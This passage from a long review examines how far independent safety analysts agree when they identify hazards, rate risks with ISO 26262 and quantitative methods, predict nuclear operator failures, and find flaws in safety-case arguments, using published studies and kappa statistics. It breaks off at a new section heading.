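In Suokas's experiments, HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards in the accident reports used for comparison. Suokas and Pyy (1988) later found a lower figure across four methods, including HAZOP and failure modes and effects analysis, in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants, added 18 from a data bank, and judged which contributing factors the methods would have identified. The overall share was 55%, with 66% for physical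 factors, 49% for human factors and 33% for factors in management and information. Nobody carried out the analyses to test these judgements. If the judgements are right, two teams that use the same method will tend to miss the same management failures.

Chemical companies often run the same process at several sites and study the hazards of each site separately, which gives another way to compare teams. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (Schmidt and Herbig, 2019) compared HAZOP studies for two processes, each used at several sites. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in every site's study. As a rough illustration, if three sites each had the same independent chance of finding any given hazard, that chance would have to be about 63% for the two outcomes to be equally common.

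Schmidt and Herbig acknowledge, however, that plants of the same type are never quite identical. Downes, in *The Benefits of Comparing Similar Hazards across 'Sister' Plants*, notes that a company may have built such plants at different times, with different technology and capacity. *Effective revalidation of risk assessments*, a paper on updating old HAZOP studies, says that even identical equipment stops being identical after installation because people operate it differently. Some hazards that only one site reported may therefore have existed only there. Schmidt and Herbig still conclude that a HAZOP is not objective and that its results depend on who does it. They value it for the discipline it imposes on a team and the record it leaves of the team's judgements.

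### Whether a more structured method helps

Suokas blamed many omissions on the search procedures, which gave analysts rules of thumb instead of a fixed sequence of steps. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method, has more structure. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, either people or machines, that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller:

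- fails to give it,
- gives it when it should not,
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

This leaves less room for teams with the same diagram to diverge. The program that Tetteh and colleagues describe creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and question, so the language model cannot skip one. But the result is only as complete as the diagram. If a team leaves the maintenance crew out of it, nobody will ask about the crew's commands. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that analysts draw the diagram differently depending on their perspective, which significantly affects the outcome.

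The available tests do not show high reliability. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) reports whether people using STPA and two other methods got the same results twice. STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability was only weak to moderate, as was its validity against a reference analysis. The other two methods did no better. The study tested whether people could repeat their own results, which ought to be easier than getting separate teams to agree.

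Researchers have tested agreement between analysts more closely for STAMP-CAST, which applies the same theory to past accidents. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) had 30 safety practitioners use it to analyse the 2018 collision in which an Uber automated car killed a pedestrian, then repeat the analysis four weeks later. It also compared the results of ten of the more experienced participants with each other. The median correlation between two people's results was 0.49, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no relationship. Two rival methods scored 0.31 and 0.34.

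The average correlation between a participant's first and second attempts with STAMP-CAST was almost the same, at 0.47. The two figures come from different groups, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement between analysts does not come from settled differences of opinion, because people differed from their own earlier answers about as much as they differed from each other.

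The task was also easier than a real search for hazards. The researchers supplied the control diagram and a list of 17 contributing factors, and participants only had to match each factor to a part of the diagram and classify it. They would probably have agreed less if they had drawn the diagram and found the factors themselves. But most participants were new to the method and had one hour for the analysis, so an experienced team with more time might do better.

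Two teams that both say they used STPA may not have used the same method. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) reports an audit of a US government project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. Thomas and Young scored the project on 70 items from a standard for the method. The project had fully addressed none of them and had not addressed 57 at all. The standard appeared only in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start, but Thomas and Young found that the team used STPA's vocabulary while skipping most of the required work. If another team had applied STPA properly to the same system, a low overlap between the two teams' hazards would have been weak evidence about STPA itself.

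There is better evidence that STPA can find real hazards. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) describes a project in which aviation regulators learned the method and applied it to aircraft systems that were already approved. One system automatically shuts down an engine that is stuck at high thrust. The regulators found several ways its software could shut down both engines in flight, including one that required no component to fail. A separate team found in records of real events that the system had shut down both engines on an aircraft in 2016 and again in 2018, because of flaws the regulators had identified. The regulators had not known about the 2016 event when they did their analysis.

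This is impressive, but it does not show how often STPA misses something. The presentation describes two successful matches but does not count the real events that the analysis failed to anticipate. Thomas is also one of the method's developers. The project did not compare independent teams, so another group of regulators might have missed the flaws that this one found.

### Whether to merge the lists

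If each team finds only some of the hazards, the obvious remedy is to combine several teams' lists. Dallat, Salmon and Goode, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, tested this with a method that looks for risks across a whole organisation. Individual participants did poorly against an expert analysis, but their combined lists did much better. Subject experts also reviewed the "false alarms", which were risks that participants had reported but that were not in the expert analysis, and concluded that some might be credible.

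*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* argues against combining lists from unreliable analyses, because this adds false alarms as well as real findings and makes the useful entries harder to see. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) proposes a theory of AI assistance in safety engineering. In one arrangement, people and an AI system analyse a system separately, and a lead analyst then merges the results. The theory measures quality as the share of real safety issues that the final analysis contains. Adding entries can therefore never lower the score, so the objection does not arise. But reviewers have limited time, and hundreds of doubtful entries could distract them from the serious ones.

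For hazard analysis, the case for merging still seems stronger, because a missing hazard may have no controls, while a false entry takes some time to check. How much merging helps depends on how different the teams are. Merging the two hospital lists raised the number of failures from 50 to 83, but neither list included omitted doses. A third team with the same background and method might have missed them too, but anyone who read the trust's incident reports would have found them.

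## Do experts give the same hazard the same risk rating

After listing hazards, a team usually rates the risk of each one to decide how much effort it deserves. The two defence contractors gave the same severity to about two thirds of the hazards they shared. But severity is only one part of a risk rating, and carmakers combine it with two other factors.

### How carmakers rate a hazard

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. In the 2011 version, which Khastgir and colleagues describe, engineers put each hazardous event into three classes:

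- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and concerns how often a vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. E2 means a few times a year for most drivers, E3 at least once a month, and E4 almost every drive.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and concerns whether the people involved could avoid the harm. At C1 at least 99% of them usually could, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than that.

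A table converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The lowest result is QM, for "quality management", which adds no requirements from the standard. Above it are levels A to D, with D the most demanding. The table has 36 cells, but the result depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

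Suppose a fault makes a car brake hard on a motorway with another car close behind. In this invented case, each row changes one judgement and keeps the changes above it:

| Judgement | Classes | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver behind could die, cars follow closely on almost every drive, and fewer than 90% of drivers would avoid the crash | S3, E4, C3 | 10 | D |
| 92% of drivers would avoid the crash | S3, E4, C2 | 9 | C |
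| Cars follow this closely about once a month | S3, E3, C2 | 8 | B |
| The injuries would be severe but not fatal | S2, E3, C2 | 7 | A |

None of these judgements is unreasonable, and each differs from the first row by one step. Together they lower the hazard from the most demanding level to the least demanding one above QM. Differences can also cancel out. An assessor who chooses S3, E3 and C3 and another who chooses S2, E4 and C3 disagree about two of the three inputs, but both give the hazard level C.

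The level affects how much work follows. For levels C and D, the standard highly recommends a test that compares the software with the model behind it, while for A and B it only recommends one. Khastgir and colleagues note that such tests add considerable cost and so give carmakers a reason to prefer low ratings.

### Three groups and a driverless pod

Khastgir and colleagues held a workshop with 12 practitioners from Europe and North America to see how far experts agree on these levels. Eight were automotive safety specialists who had taken part in international discussions of the standard. The other four were engineers who used its principles in their work.

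The participants worked in three groups of four and rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The pod had an emergency stop button but no steering wheel or pedals. In one event it ran into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it braked when it should not have. The groups rated both events in each of four 25-minute rounds. Members changed groups after the first and third rounds, while each group's moderator stayed. After the second round, the researchers handed out rules for rating severity and controllability. They wrote none for exposure, because they and other experts thought the rating would almost certainly be E4.

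| Round | Rules | Collision with pedestrian or cyclist | Unintended braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | No | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | Three different levels, up to two apart |
| 4 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | A, A, A |

These numbers only weakly support Khastgir and colleagues' conclusion that their approach reduced variation. The gaps between the highest and lowest ratings add up to eight levels in the rounds without rules and six in the rounds with them. The whole improvement depends on one unanimous result. If each group had picked at random from three neighbouring levels, there would have been a 38% chance of at least one unanimous result in the two rounds with rules.

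Rounds two and three give the clearest comparison, because the groups had the same members and only the rules were new. Two of the three groups agreed on each event in round two, but no two groups agreed on either event in round three. The later agreement on braking may be due as much to practice as to the rules, since two groups had already chosen A before they saw any rules and everyone had discussed the event three times by then. No comparison group went through four rounds without rules.

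The agreement was also partly due to the table, which gives some different combinations of classes the same rating. In round four, two groups rated the severity of unintended braking S1 and the third rated it S2. All three reached A, so the third group must have chosen a lower class for exposure or controllability than the others did. In round two, all three groups rated the severity of the collision S3, but their final ratings ranged from QM to C because they disagreed, only on exposure and controllability. Exposure varied a lot, although the researchers had expected it to be constant.

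### How a rule can move the disagreement

The rules for severity were a lookup table, so anyone who looks up the same numbers gets the same rating. If the pod was moving at more than 16 km/h, the rating was S2 for a pedestrian approaching at less than 2 km/h and S3 for one approaching at between 2 and 6 km/h. If the pod was moving at less than 11 km/h and the pedestrian was standing still, the rating was S0.

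But the groups did not have the same speeds to work from, because the event description, "Pod travels into pedestrian / cyclist", gave no speed for either. One group could picture a pedestrian standing in the road and another a pedestrian walking towards the pod, and both could apply the rule correctly and get different ratings. The oncoming speed is also unclear when someone crosses from the side. All three groups had just agreed on S3 for this event, but with the rules, two rated it S2 and one rated it S3.

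Khastgir and colleagues found that the groups had started from different assumptions about the pod and the hazard. The researchers had shortened the rules for the workshop, leaving out factors such as the type of collision, so the participants made their own assumptions about these. For both events, ratings of controllability varied more with the rules than without them. Two groups still thought the rules made the process more objective, while the third said the rules were open to interpretation.

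A fuller description of the event would probably have brought the ratings closer together, but whoever wrote it would then have had to decide how fast the pod was going, instead of the groups. Khastgir and colleagues plan to revise the rules until all groups agree, and to ask experts whether the rules are valid.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Calculating risk in numbers might leave less room for opinion than choosing between a few broad classes. The European Commission has twice tested this by having several teams analyse an ammonia plant. The Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, organised the first exercise. The aims of the exercise, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, included comparing methods and data, and establishing the sources and size of the uncertainties.

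The second was the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from government bodies, research institutes and consultancies analysed the same storage plant, which had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia and ten smaller pressurised tanks. The teams shared the plant's documents, one site visit and a long list of answers to their questions.

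Six teams estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen. On some, their answers differed by a factor of more than 10,000. The coordinators then gave everyone common figures for such things as the length of the pipes and the number of deliveries, and the teams calculated again. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for four of the accidents:

| Accident | Own assumptions | Common assumptions |
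|---|---|---|
| A 10-inch pipe ruptures | 20,000 | 6 |
| A 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank ruptures | 6,800 | 44 |
| A truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

The result for the 10-inch pipe is encouraging because the teams were analysing different things, much like the groups with their different pedestrians. One team considered 10 metres of pipe and others up to 900. One assumed that the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed constant use.

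For the unloading arm, one team divided the accident into four causes, including a truck that moves during unloading and a badly connected flange. Published failure data existed for only one of the four, so the team guessed the rest, and most of its estimate came from those guesses. Without that team's estimate, the highest would be 40 times the lowest. Lauridsen and colleagues call the team's estimate exceptionally pessimistic. It may be, but the team also considered causes that have no published data, and the exercise doesn't show that those causes are rare.

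The six teams agreed much more closely on the order of the accidents by likelihood than on their estimated frequencies. All six put the bursting of a truck's tank among the least likely. That agreement weakened in the second calculation, when one team's estimate for this accident rose from about 7 in a billion per year to nearly 5 in a million, above several of its other estimates. The seventh team, instead of calculating frequencies, counted how many independent barriers would have to fail, without considering how strong each one was. By that count, the same accident was one of the two most likely.

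Estimates of the consequences differed too. One team estimated that if one of the pressurised tanks burst, the gas could kill 1% of people at a distance of 570 metres, while another put that distance at 3,800 metres. For the refrigerated tank, the teams defined "catastrophic rupture" differently. Some assumed that the whole contents would escape at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid. Lauridsen and colleagues rank the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty.

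These differences would matter to a town planner. On the combined results, the zone where a permanent resident would face a yearly risk of death of at least 1 in 100,000 had an average radius of 125 metres for one team and 1,310 metres for another. A planner who commissioned only one analysis would not see this difference. The team's own error range might not reflect it either, because in an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, single teams gave ranges much narrower than the spread between teams.

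### Predictions and what operators did

Nobody could check the ammonia estimates against real accidents at the plant. In human reliability analysis (HRA), analysts estimate how likely operators are to fail at a task, and researchers can test those estimates by putting operators in a simulator and counting the failures. According to Boring, Forester and colleagues, this comparison with data is the main difference between the International HRA Empirical Study and earlier benchmarks, which compared methods with each other.

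*The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how 14 crews of licensed operators handled simulated nuclear plant accidents in Halden, Norway. Without knowing how the crews had done, thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each task, mostly with a different method for each team. Even excluding the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the predictions differed by a factor of up to 100 for one type of accident and about 10 for the other. No method gave consistently higher predictions than the others, so a regulator could not correct for the differences by learning which methods overestimate relative to the rest.

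In one accident, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crews had to start emergency cooling once the water level in two of the three generators fell below 12%. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), a joint account of this study and a later American one, reports that the harder version was difficult because two of the three gauges stuck slightly above 12%, so the condition in the written procedure was never met. Seven of ten crews started the cooling too late to meet the study's criterion. Most teams had put the chance of failure above 10%, but many of their estimates were still too low.

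All seven crews then started the cooling in time to prevent damage to the reactor core. Most analysts had made the usual assumption that a crew that fails once is more likely to fail again, and they overestimated the chance of failure on this second task after underestimating it on the first.

The simulator is a much weaker check on easy tasks. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 13%. Two teams' estimates could differ by a factor of 100 and both be consistent with that result. The researchers therefore also ranked the tasks by how much difficulty the crews had with them, and gave this ranking more weight than the exact probabilities. Even the failure counts need careful interpretation, because the criteria for success were often stricter than in an ordinary plant analysis.

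The international study could not show how closely two teams using the same method would agree, because nearly every method had only one team. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports on a follow-up in which nine teams predicted the performance of four crews at an American plant. Four methods had two teams each. For most tasks, the predictions of teams using the same method differed by a factor of about 10 or less.

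That is better than the spread in the international study, but the method may not be the only reason. The analysts also visited the plant and interviewed its staff, and some had taken part in the first study. The remaining differences came largely from decisions that the methods left to the analysts, such as how finely to divide a task or whether to assume that a crew would notice and correct its own mistake.

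Most teams correctly identified which tasks were hard and which were easy, but many underestimated the hardest, which all four crews failed. Although all the teams identified the easiest task, their estimates for it differed widely. Liao and colleagues suggest that the field has no agreed failure rate for good conditions.

### Two assessors and fifteen security controls

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) reports closer agreement on a much narrower task. Two assessors scored 15 security controls in each of two open-source projects for running AI models, KServe and vLLM, from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). A control might be a limit on how many requests a user can send, or an automatic scan for known vulnerabilities.

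| Measure over 30 pairs of scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Same score | 60% |
| Within one level | 97% |
| Kappa, unweighted | 0.41 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.58 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.73 |

The 97% overstates how well the assessors agreed. The scale has only four levels, so two assessors who gave these scores in random order would be within one level of each other 68% of the time. Also, both assessors gave a 0 in half of the 18 exact matches. Linear-weighted kappa, which accounts for chance, is probably the fairest single figure. It still shows real agreement, but with only two assessors, we can't know how typical they were.

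Several things made agreement easier here than in the pod workshop or the ammonia project. Both assessors looked at the same frozen copy of each project. A published list named the files that could count as evidence for each control, and a control with no evidence in those files scored 0. Huang and colleagues chose the 15 controls from a longer list of 62 because a public copy of the software could contain evidence for them. The assessors had to establish what was in the files, not imagine an accident or estimate how often one would happen, and the scores do not measure how likely an attack is.

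Huang and colleagues write that the contents of the files determine the scores, but the assessors still disagreed on 12 of the 30. Many disagreements arose where a document described a practice but no file showed that the project enforced it. For vulnerability scanning in KServe, one assessor gave a 0 and the other a 2. The assessors had a list of files to check, but they still had to judge whether a written intention counted as a control.

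Even a one-level difference between assessors can change the final results if it is at the bottom of the scale. The framework gives an attack the highest feasibility rating if any essential defence against it scores 0, so changing one defence's score to or from 0 can change the rating of every attack that defence is essential against. In 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not. Huang and colleagues nevertheless expect the disagreements to have little effect on the final results, because nearly all of them were only one level.

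## Do reviewers find the same flaws in an argument

A safety argument can contain bad reasoning even if its hazard list is complete and its ratings are sensible. Finding flaws unaided is a different task from judging a flaw that someone else has proposed. In the infusion pump example, many reviewers might never think of a nurse entering the wrong drug concentration, but most would probably accept the objection once they saw it. Two reviewers can therefore write very different lists of flaws and still agree about every entry on both. They can also examine the same sentence and disagree about whether it is flawed.

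### Two reviewers and three safety cases

The most direct evidence on unaided searching dates from 2006, when Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for fallacies in published safety cases. A fallacy is a faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a circular argument. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow:

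- A plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace. The reviewers read only its nine pages of GSN diagrams.
- A store for radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. This argument had 22 pages of text and claimed that the clay would be stable enough for at least ten million years.
- A preliminary argument that European airspace would remain safe under a single air traffic organisation. The reviewers read two pages of diagrams.

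Two team members separately read each argument, highlighted any reasoning that looked faulty and noted why. They then combined their notes and agreed on which described real fallacies.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined list | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Waste store | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The last column follows from the others by subtraction, after excluding one of reviewer A's three entries for the waste store, which both reviewers later decided was sound reasoning. Across the three cases, the reviewers found 45 fallacies, 8 of which (18%) were on both lists. The two hospital teams' lists of failures overlapped by about the same proportion.

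The reviewers did agree on one important flaw in the whole-airspace case. Its arguments treated each region or rule separately and left out interactions, such as a controller in one region handing an aircraft over to a controller in the next. But in the aircraft separation case, the two reviewers each flagged two pieces of ambiguous language, with none in common. This may be because a reader who has settled on one meaning of a phrase can fail to notice another.

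Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to get a more complete list, not to test their consistency, but they still considered the difference significant. Reviewer A found a greater variety of fallacies, and they thought this might be because A had more experience with logic.

### One flaw or fifteen

In the aircraft separation case, the overlap between the flaws reviewers found depends heavily on how one counts. The most common fallacy was "using the wrong reasons", meaning that the evidence did not bear on the claim. For example, four premises were meant to show that there was enough evidence for the design of the flight crews' training, but only one was relevant. The other three stated that people had specified parts of the training programme, which does not show that the design was good.

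There were 16 instances of this fallacy, and 15 of them were repetitions of the same inference. Reviewer B flagged all 15, while reviewer A flagged the first few and then ignored the rest. It follows from the published totals that all four fallacies the reviewers shared were instances of this one inference. The same reading of the document could therefore give at least three results:

| Way of counting | A | B | Found by both | Share of all fallacies |
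|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15 | 18 | 4 | 14% of 29 |
| If A had flagged every repetition | 26 | 18 | 15 | 52% of 29 |
| If the repeated inference counts once | 12 | 4 | 1 | 7% of 15 |

An engineer correcting the document needs to know every place where the flaw occurs. But the last row is the best measure of whether two reviewers notice the same problems, and by that measure they both found just one of the same flaws.

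Reviewers may also give the same flaw different names. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, does not expect perfect agreement between reviewers, because one bad step may fit the definitions of several fallacies. If one reviewer called a passage a hasty generalisation and the other said it used the wrong reasons, a tally by type could count it twice. The published totals do not show whether this happened.

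Software that checks logic could not have replaced these reviewers. Graydon points out that none of the seven kinds of fallacy in the three cases is strictly a matter of form. For example, he gives a program the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the fictional Desert Bank is a bank, and the program proves that Desert Bank is next to a river. A person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings, but the program can't detect this because it works only with the symbols.

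### Why there is so little other evidence

Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would mark the fallacious arguments in a set of safety arguments. Published experiments of this kind appear to be very scarce. Graydon found that it was not known how well people spot even formal fallacies, which are visible in an argument's structure, and suggested experiments to find out. Most related experiments concern other tasks. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports a test of whether the choice of notation affects how people structure the arguments they write. *Expert assessment of arguments* (Cyra and Górski, 2008) reports experiments to validate and calibrate a method for rating arguments.

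One reason for the scarcity is a lack of material. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) searched twenty years of literature for published safety arguments with defeaters. Even after adding arguments of their own, they had only six, from ten papers. Many other papers contained part of an assurance case but did not mention defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, because people currently describe them inconsistently, which makes them hard to review. The researchers have not yet tested the form with users.

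Ordinary reviews rarely produce usable data either, because having two people do the same work would be wasteful. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, two reviewers looked for defeaters in separate branches of the argument and then criticised each other's work. This covers more of the argument but leaves no overlap to measure. Some low overlap may be deliberate. One practitioner interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reported that "reviewers review against different checklists". If one checklist covers the evidence and another covers the structure of the argument, the reviewers should find different flaws.

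One study, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), compares people with a language model. Eight practitioners worked on assurance cases with a model that proposed defeaters. Only people found about 23% of the defeaters, and only the model found about 30%. If both percentages are of the same total, people and the model had a little under half of the defeaters in common. That is a much larger overlap than the 2006 reviewers had, but the practitioners were using the model as they worked, so the two searches may not have been independent.

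### Judging a flaw that someone else has found

The 2006 study also suggests that judging whether a flaw is real may be easier than finding it. Of the 45 fallacies on the combined lists, 37 had come from only one reviewer, and the other accepted them in discussion. This is weak evidence of agreement, since the reviewers were colleagues trying to reach a consensus. Still, each had overlooked many flaws that they recognised once the other pointed them out.

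In the entry they rejected, Reviewer A had said that the waste store's argument was "arguing from ignorance", which means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. Graydon describes a householder who opens her garage, sees no car and concludes that none is there. She also relies on a lack of evidence, but her argument is good because she would have seen a car if one were there. Whether such an argument is a fallacy depends on how thorough the search was, and a reviewer may not be able to tell that from the wording.

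Specialists readily agreed with a list of defeaters for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. The system removes the particle beams before they can damage the equipment. *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, by Viger, Joyce and colleagues, describes how four engineers built an assurance case for it from public documents in about 92 days of work, looking for defeaters as they went. For example, they claimed that a large graphite block would safely absorb the beams, and a defeater was that a beam with a high energy density might overheat the block. CERN experts then reviewed the defeaters that the documents had not covered in detail, confirmed all of them and added only a handful.

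The confirmation is good evidence that these doubts were reasonable. The paper's conclusion that the method has high recall, meaning that it finds most of the valid defeaters, is harder to accept. The engineers had presented their argument to the experts before the experts reviewed it. The experts had just seen a long list of doubts, and they might have listed quite different ones if they had started with a blank page. Three of the paper's eight authors also work at CERN.

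Machine-written defeaters fared worse. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for the CERN case and for an assurance case about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The cases' developers confirmed 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. Developers know their system well but may be slow to admit a flaw in their own argument, so an independent group might have confirmed a different share.

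### Two experts score the same defeaters

Reviewers also scored how informative each of these defeaters was, based on three parts: what the flaw was, where in the argument it occurred and why it mattered. Each part received 0 if it was missing or did not meet the requirements, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Viger's example of a generic defeater is that there might be an unconsidered factor somewhere in the cruise control case, which would be true of any argument. The specific example is that the case does not consider incorrect inputs from the sensors. It includes the claim this would undermine and the reason it matters, which is that the test objectives are incomplete.

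Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, calculated how far two experts agreed on these scores. (Viger's slides mention three reviewers, and the later paper counts 172 defeaters in places, 75 for cruise control and 97 for CERN.) These were their scores for the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters:

| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
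| Reviewer 1 | 1 | 19 | 55 |
| Reviewer 2 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

They gave the same score to 42 of the 75 defeaters, so the observed agreement Po is 0.56. For the agreement expected by chance, one multiplies the two reviewers' totals for each score, adds the products and divides by 75 squared:

Pe = (1 × 1 + 19 × 24 + 55 × 50) / 75² = 3,207 / 5,625 = 0.570

kappa = (0.560 − 0.570) / (1 − 0.570) = −0.02

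The reviewers' 56% agreement is no better than chance. Each reviewer gave a 2 to about 70% of the defeaters. If they had assigned the same scores at random, they would have matched on about 43 defeaters, one more than they actually did.

The totals also narrow down how often the reviewers gave the same score. Both must have scored 36 or 37 of the defeaters a 2, when chance alone would give 36.7, and five or six a 1, when chance would give 6.1. Knowing that one reviewer thought an explanation was generic would not help predict what the other thought of it.

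Different statistics would not improve the result. Weighting the larger disagreements more heavily would make almost no difference, because each reviewer gave only one 0. Gwet's AC1, in its version for three scores, is 0.44, slightly below the 0.45 that two reviewers would get if they gave these scores at random.

The other five values of kappa are higher:

| | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
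| Cruise control | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| CERN | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

For the CERN "why" scores, the reviewers matched on 61 of 97 defeaters, when chance would give about 55. Even this is not clearly better than chance, because a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the CERN kappa at roughly −0.07 to 0.37. The interval for cruise control is −0.28 to 0.24, so the two results are compatible with each other, and neither rules out some real agreement.

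### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The reviewers agreed most on "where" for both systems, probably because checking whether a defeater names a claim in the argument is easier than checking the other parts. Even so, they seem to have applied different standards. Among 42 disputed cruise control defeaters, one reviewer gave "where" a 0 ten times and the other did so once. One may have required a reference to a particular claim, while the other accepted a description of the component.

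Some of the disagreement about the CERN defeaters also arose because one reviewer was stricter than the other. In a group of 50 disputed defeaters, one reviewer gave "what" the top score 23 times and the other 42 times. If strictness were the only problem, agreeing on a standard for the top score would remove most of the difference. But strictness cannot explain the disagreement over the cruise control "why" scores, because those reviewers were almost equally generous but disagreed about which explanations deserved the top score.

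The scale itself is a likely cause of the disagreement. Rohlinger and colleagues give two examples of how a reviewer scored the "why" part of a defeater. The reviewer gave a 2 to the explanation that people may not be able to predict or prevent a system's failures without understanding how it works internally. The reviewer gave a 1, for being too broad, to the explanation that the argument assumes the beam monitors always give timely warnings, so a fault in them could lead to a system failure. A sensible reviewer could easily have reversed the scores, since the first explanation would fit almost any system with hidden workings and the second is about a specific set of monitors.

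Kappa may also have been lower because the defeaters were too similar. The same model wrote them all in the same format, and most were good enough to score a 1 or a 2. If the set had included many plainly bad defeaters, the reviewers would probably have agreed about those, and kappa would have been higher. Rohlinger and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in interpretation and knowledge of the field. They may well be right, but these figures cannot separate those causes from the others.

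The same paper reports kappas as low as −0.50 for the defeaters left over after it used the agreed ones to train a classifier. Nearly all of these were left over because the reviewers had scored them differently, so a low kappa was inevitable and isn't a sign of even deeper disagreement.

Most importantly, an informative defeater can still be wrong. Viger calls informativeness necessary but not sufficient. About 52% of the defeaters gave concrete information in all three parts, roughly twice the share that the developers confirmed. A regulator would want to know how often two independent experts would agree that an objection is right, but the kappas only measure agreement on how well it is explained.

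### Comparison with everyday arguments

Researchers have studied much larger collections of everyday arguments. For *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (2017), Wachsmuth and colleagues had three people rate 320 arguments from online debates on 15 aspects of quality, using a three-point scale. Agreement was moderate at best. On overall quality, even the pair who agreed most had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.5, well below the minimum of 0.667 that Krippendorff recommends.

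The result probably carries over to scores such as "generic" and "specific", because in both cases people read a short text and place it on a coarse scale whose steps have no sharp boundaries. The experts who scored the defeaters knew about safety, and five of their six kappas were still below 0.4.

Naming a fallacy is a different kind of judgement, and it is difficult partly because there is no agreed vocabulary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers disagree about the names of fallacies, how to classify them and even how to define the term "fallacy". Greenwell and colleagues compared five catalogues that each defined between 32 and 107 fallacies, and reduced them to a set of 33 for use with safety arguments.

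In MAFALDA, a collection of short texts with labelled fallacies that Helwe and colleagues published in 2024, annotators could attach several labels to one passage when more than one was defensible, and a reader who gives any of them counts as correct. In the aircraft separation case, a rule like this would keep the reviewers from being counted as disagreeing when they had only given the same flaw different names. It would not help with the four ambiguous phrases, because one reviewer flagged only two of them and the other flagged only the remaining two.

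Accepting either name is also riskier for a safety argument than for an internet debate, because somebody has to fix the flaw. One traditional classification separates fallacies of relevance from fallacies of insufficient support. Greenwell and colleagues point out that an engineer would remove an irrelevant step but add evidence to an insufficient one. Two reviewers who give the same passage these two labels are recommending opposite repairs. The 2006 classification therefore groups fallacies that need similar repairs, so a difference in names within a group matters less.

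The largest difference from everyday arguments is that safety assessors can look beyond the text. The people who rated online debates mostly had only the words to go on. So did the two reviewers in 2006, who deliberately chose documents that non-specialists could follow and examined only the form of the argument. The low overlap between the flaws they found may not be typical of assessors who know the system and can ask for test reports. An engineer who knows that a car has no infrared sensors can immediately reject a claim that depends on them, though that knowledge helps much less in deciding whether an explanation deserves a 1 or a 2.

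## Do independent assessors reach the same verdict

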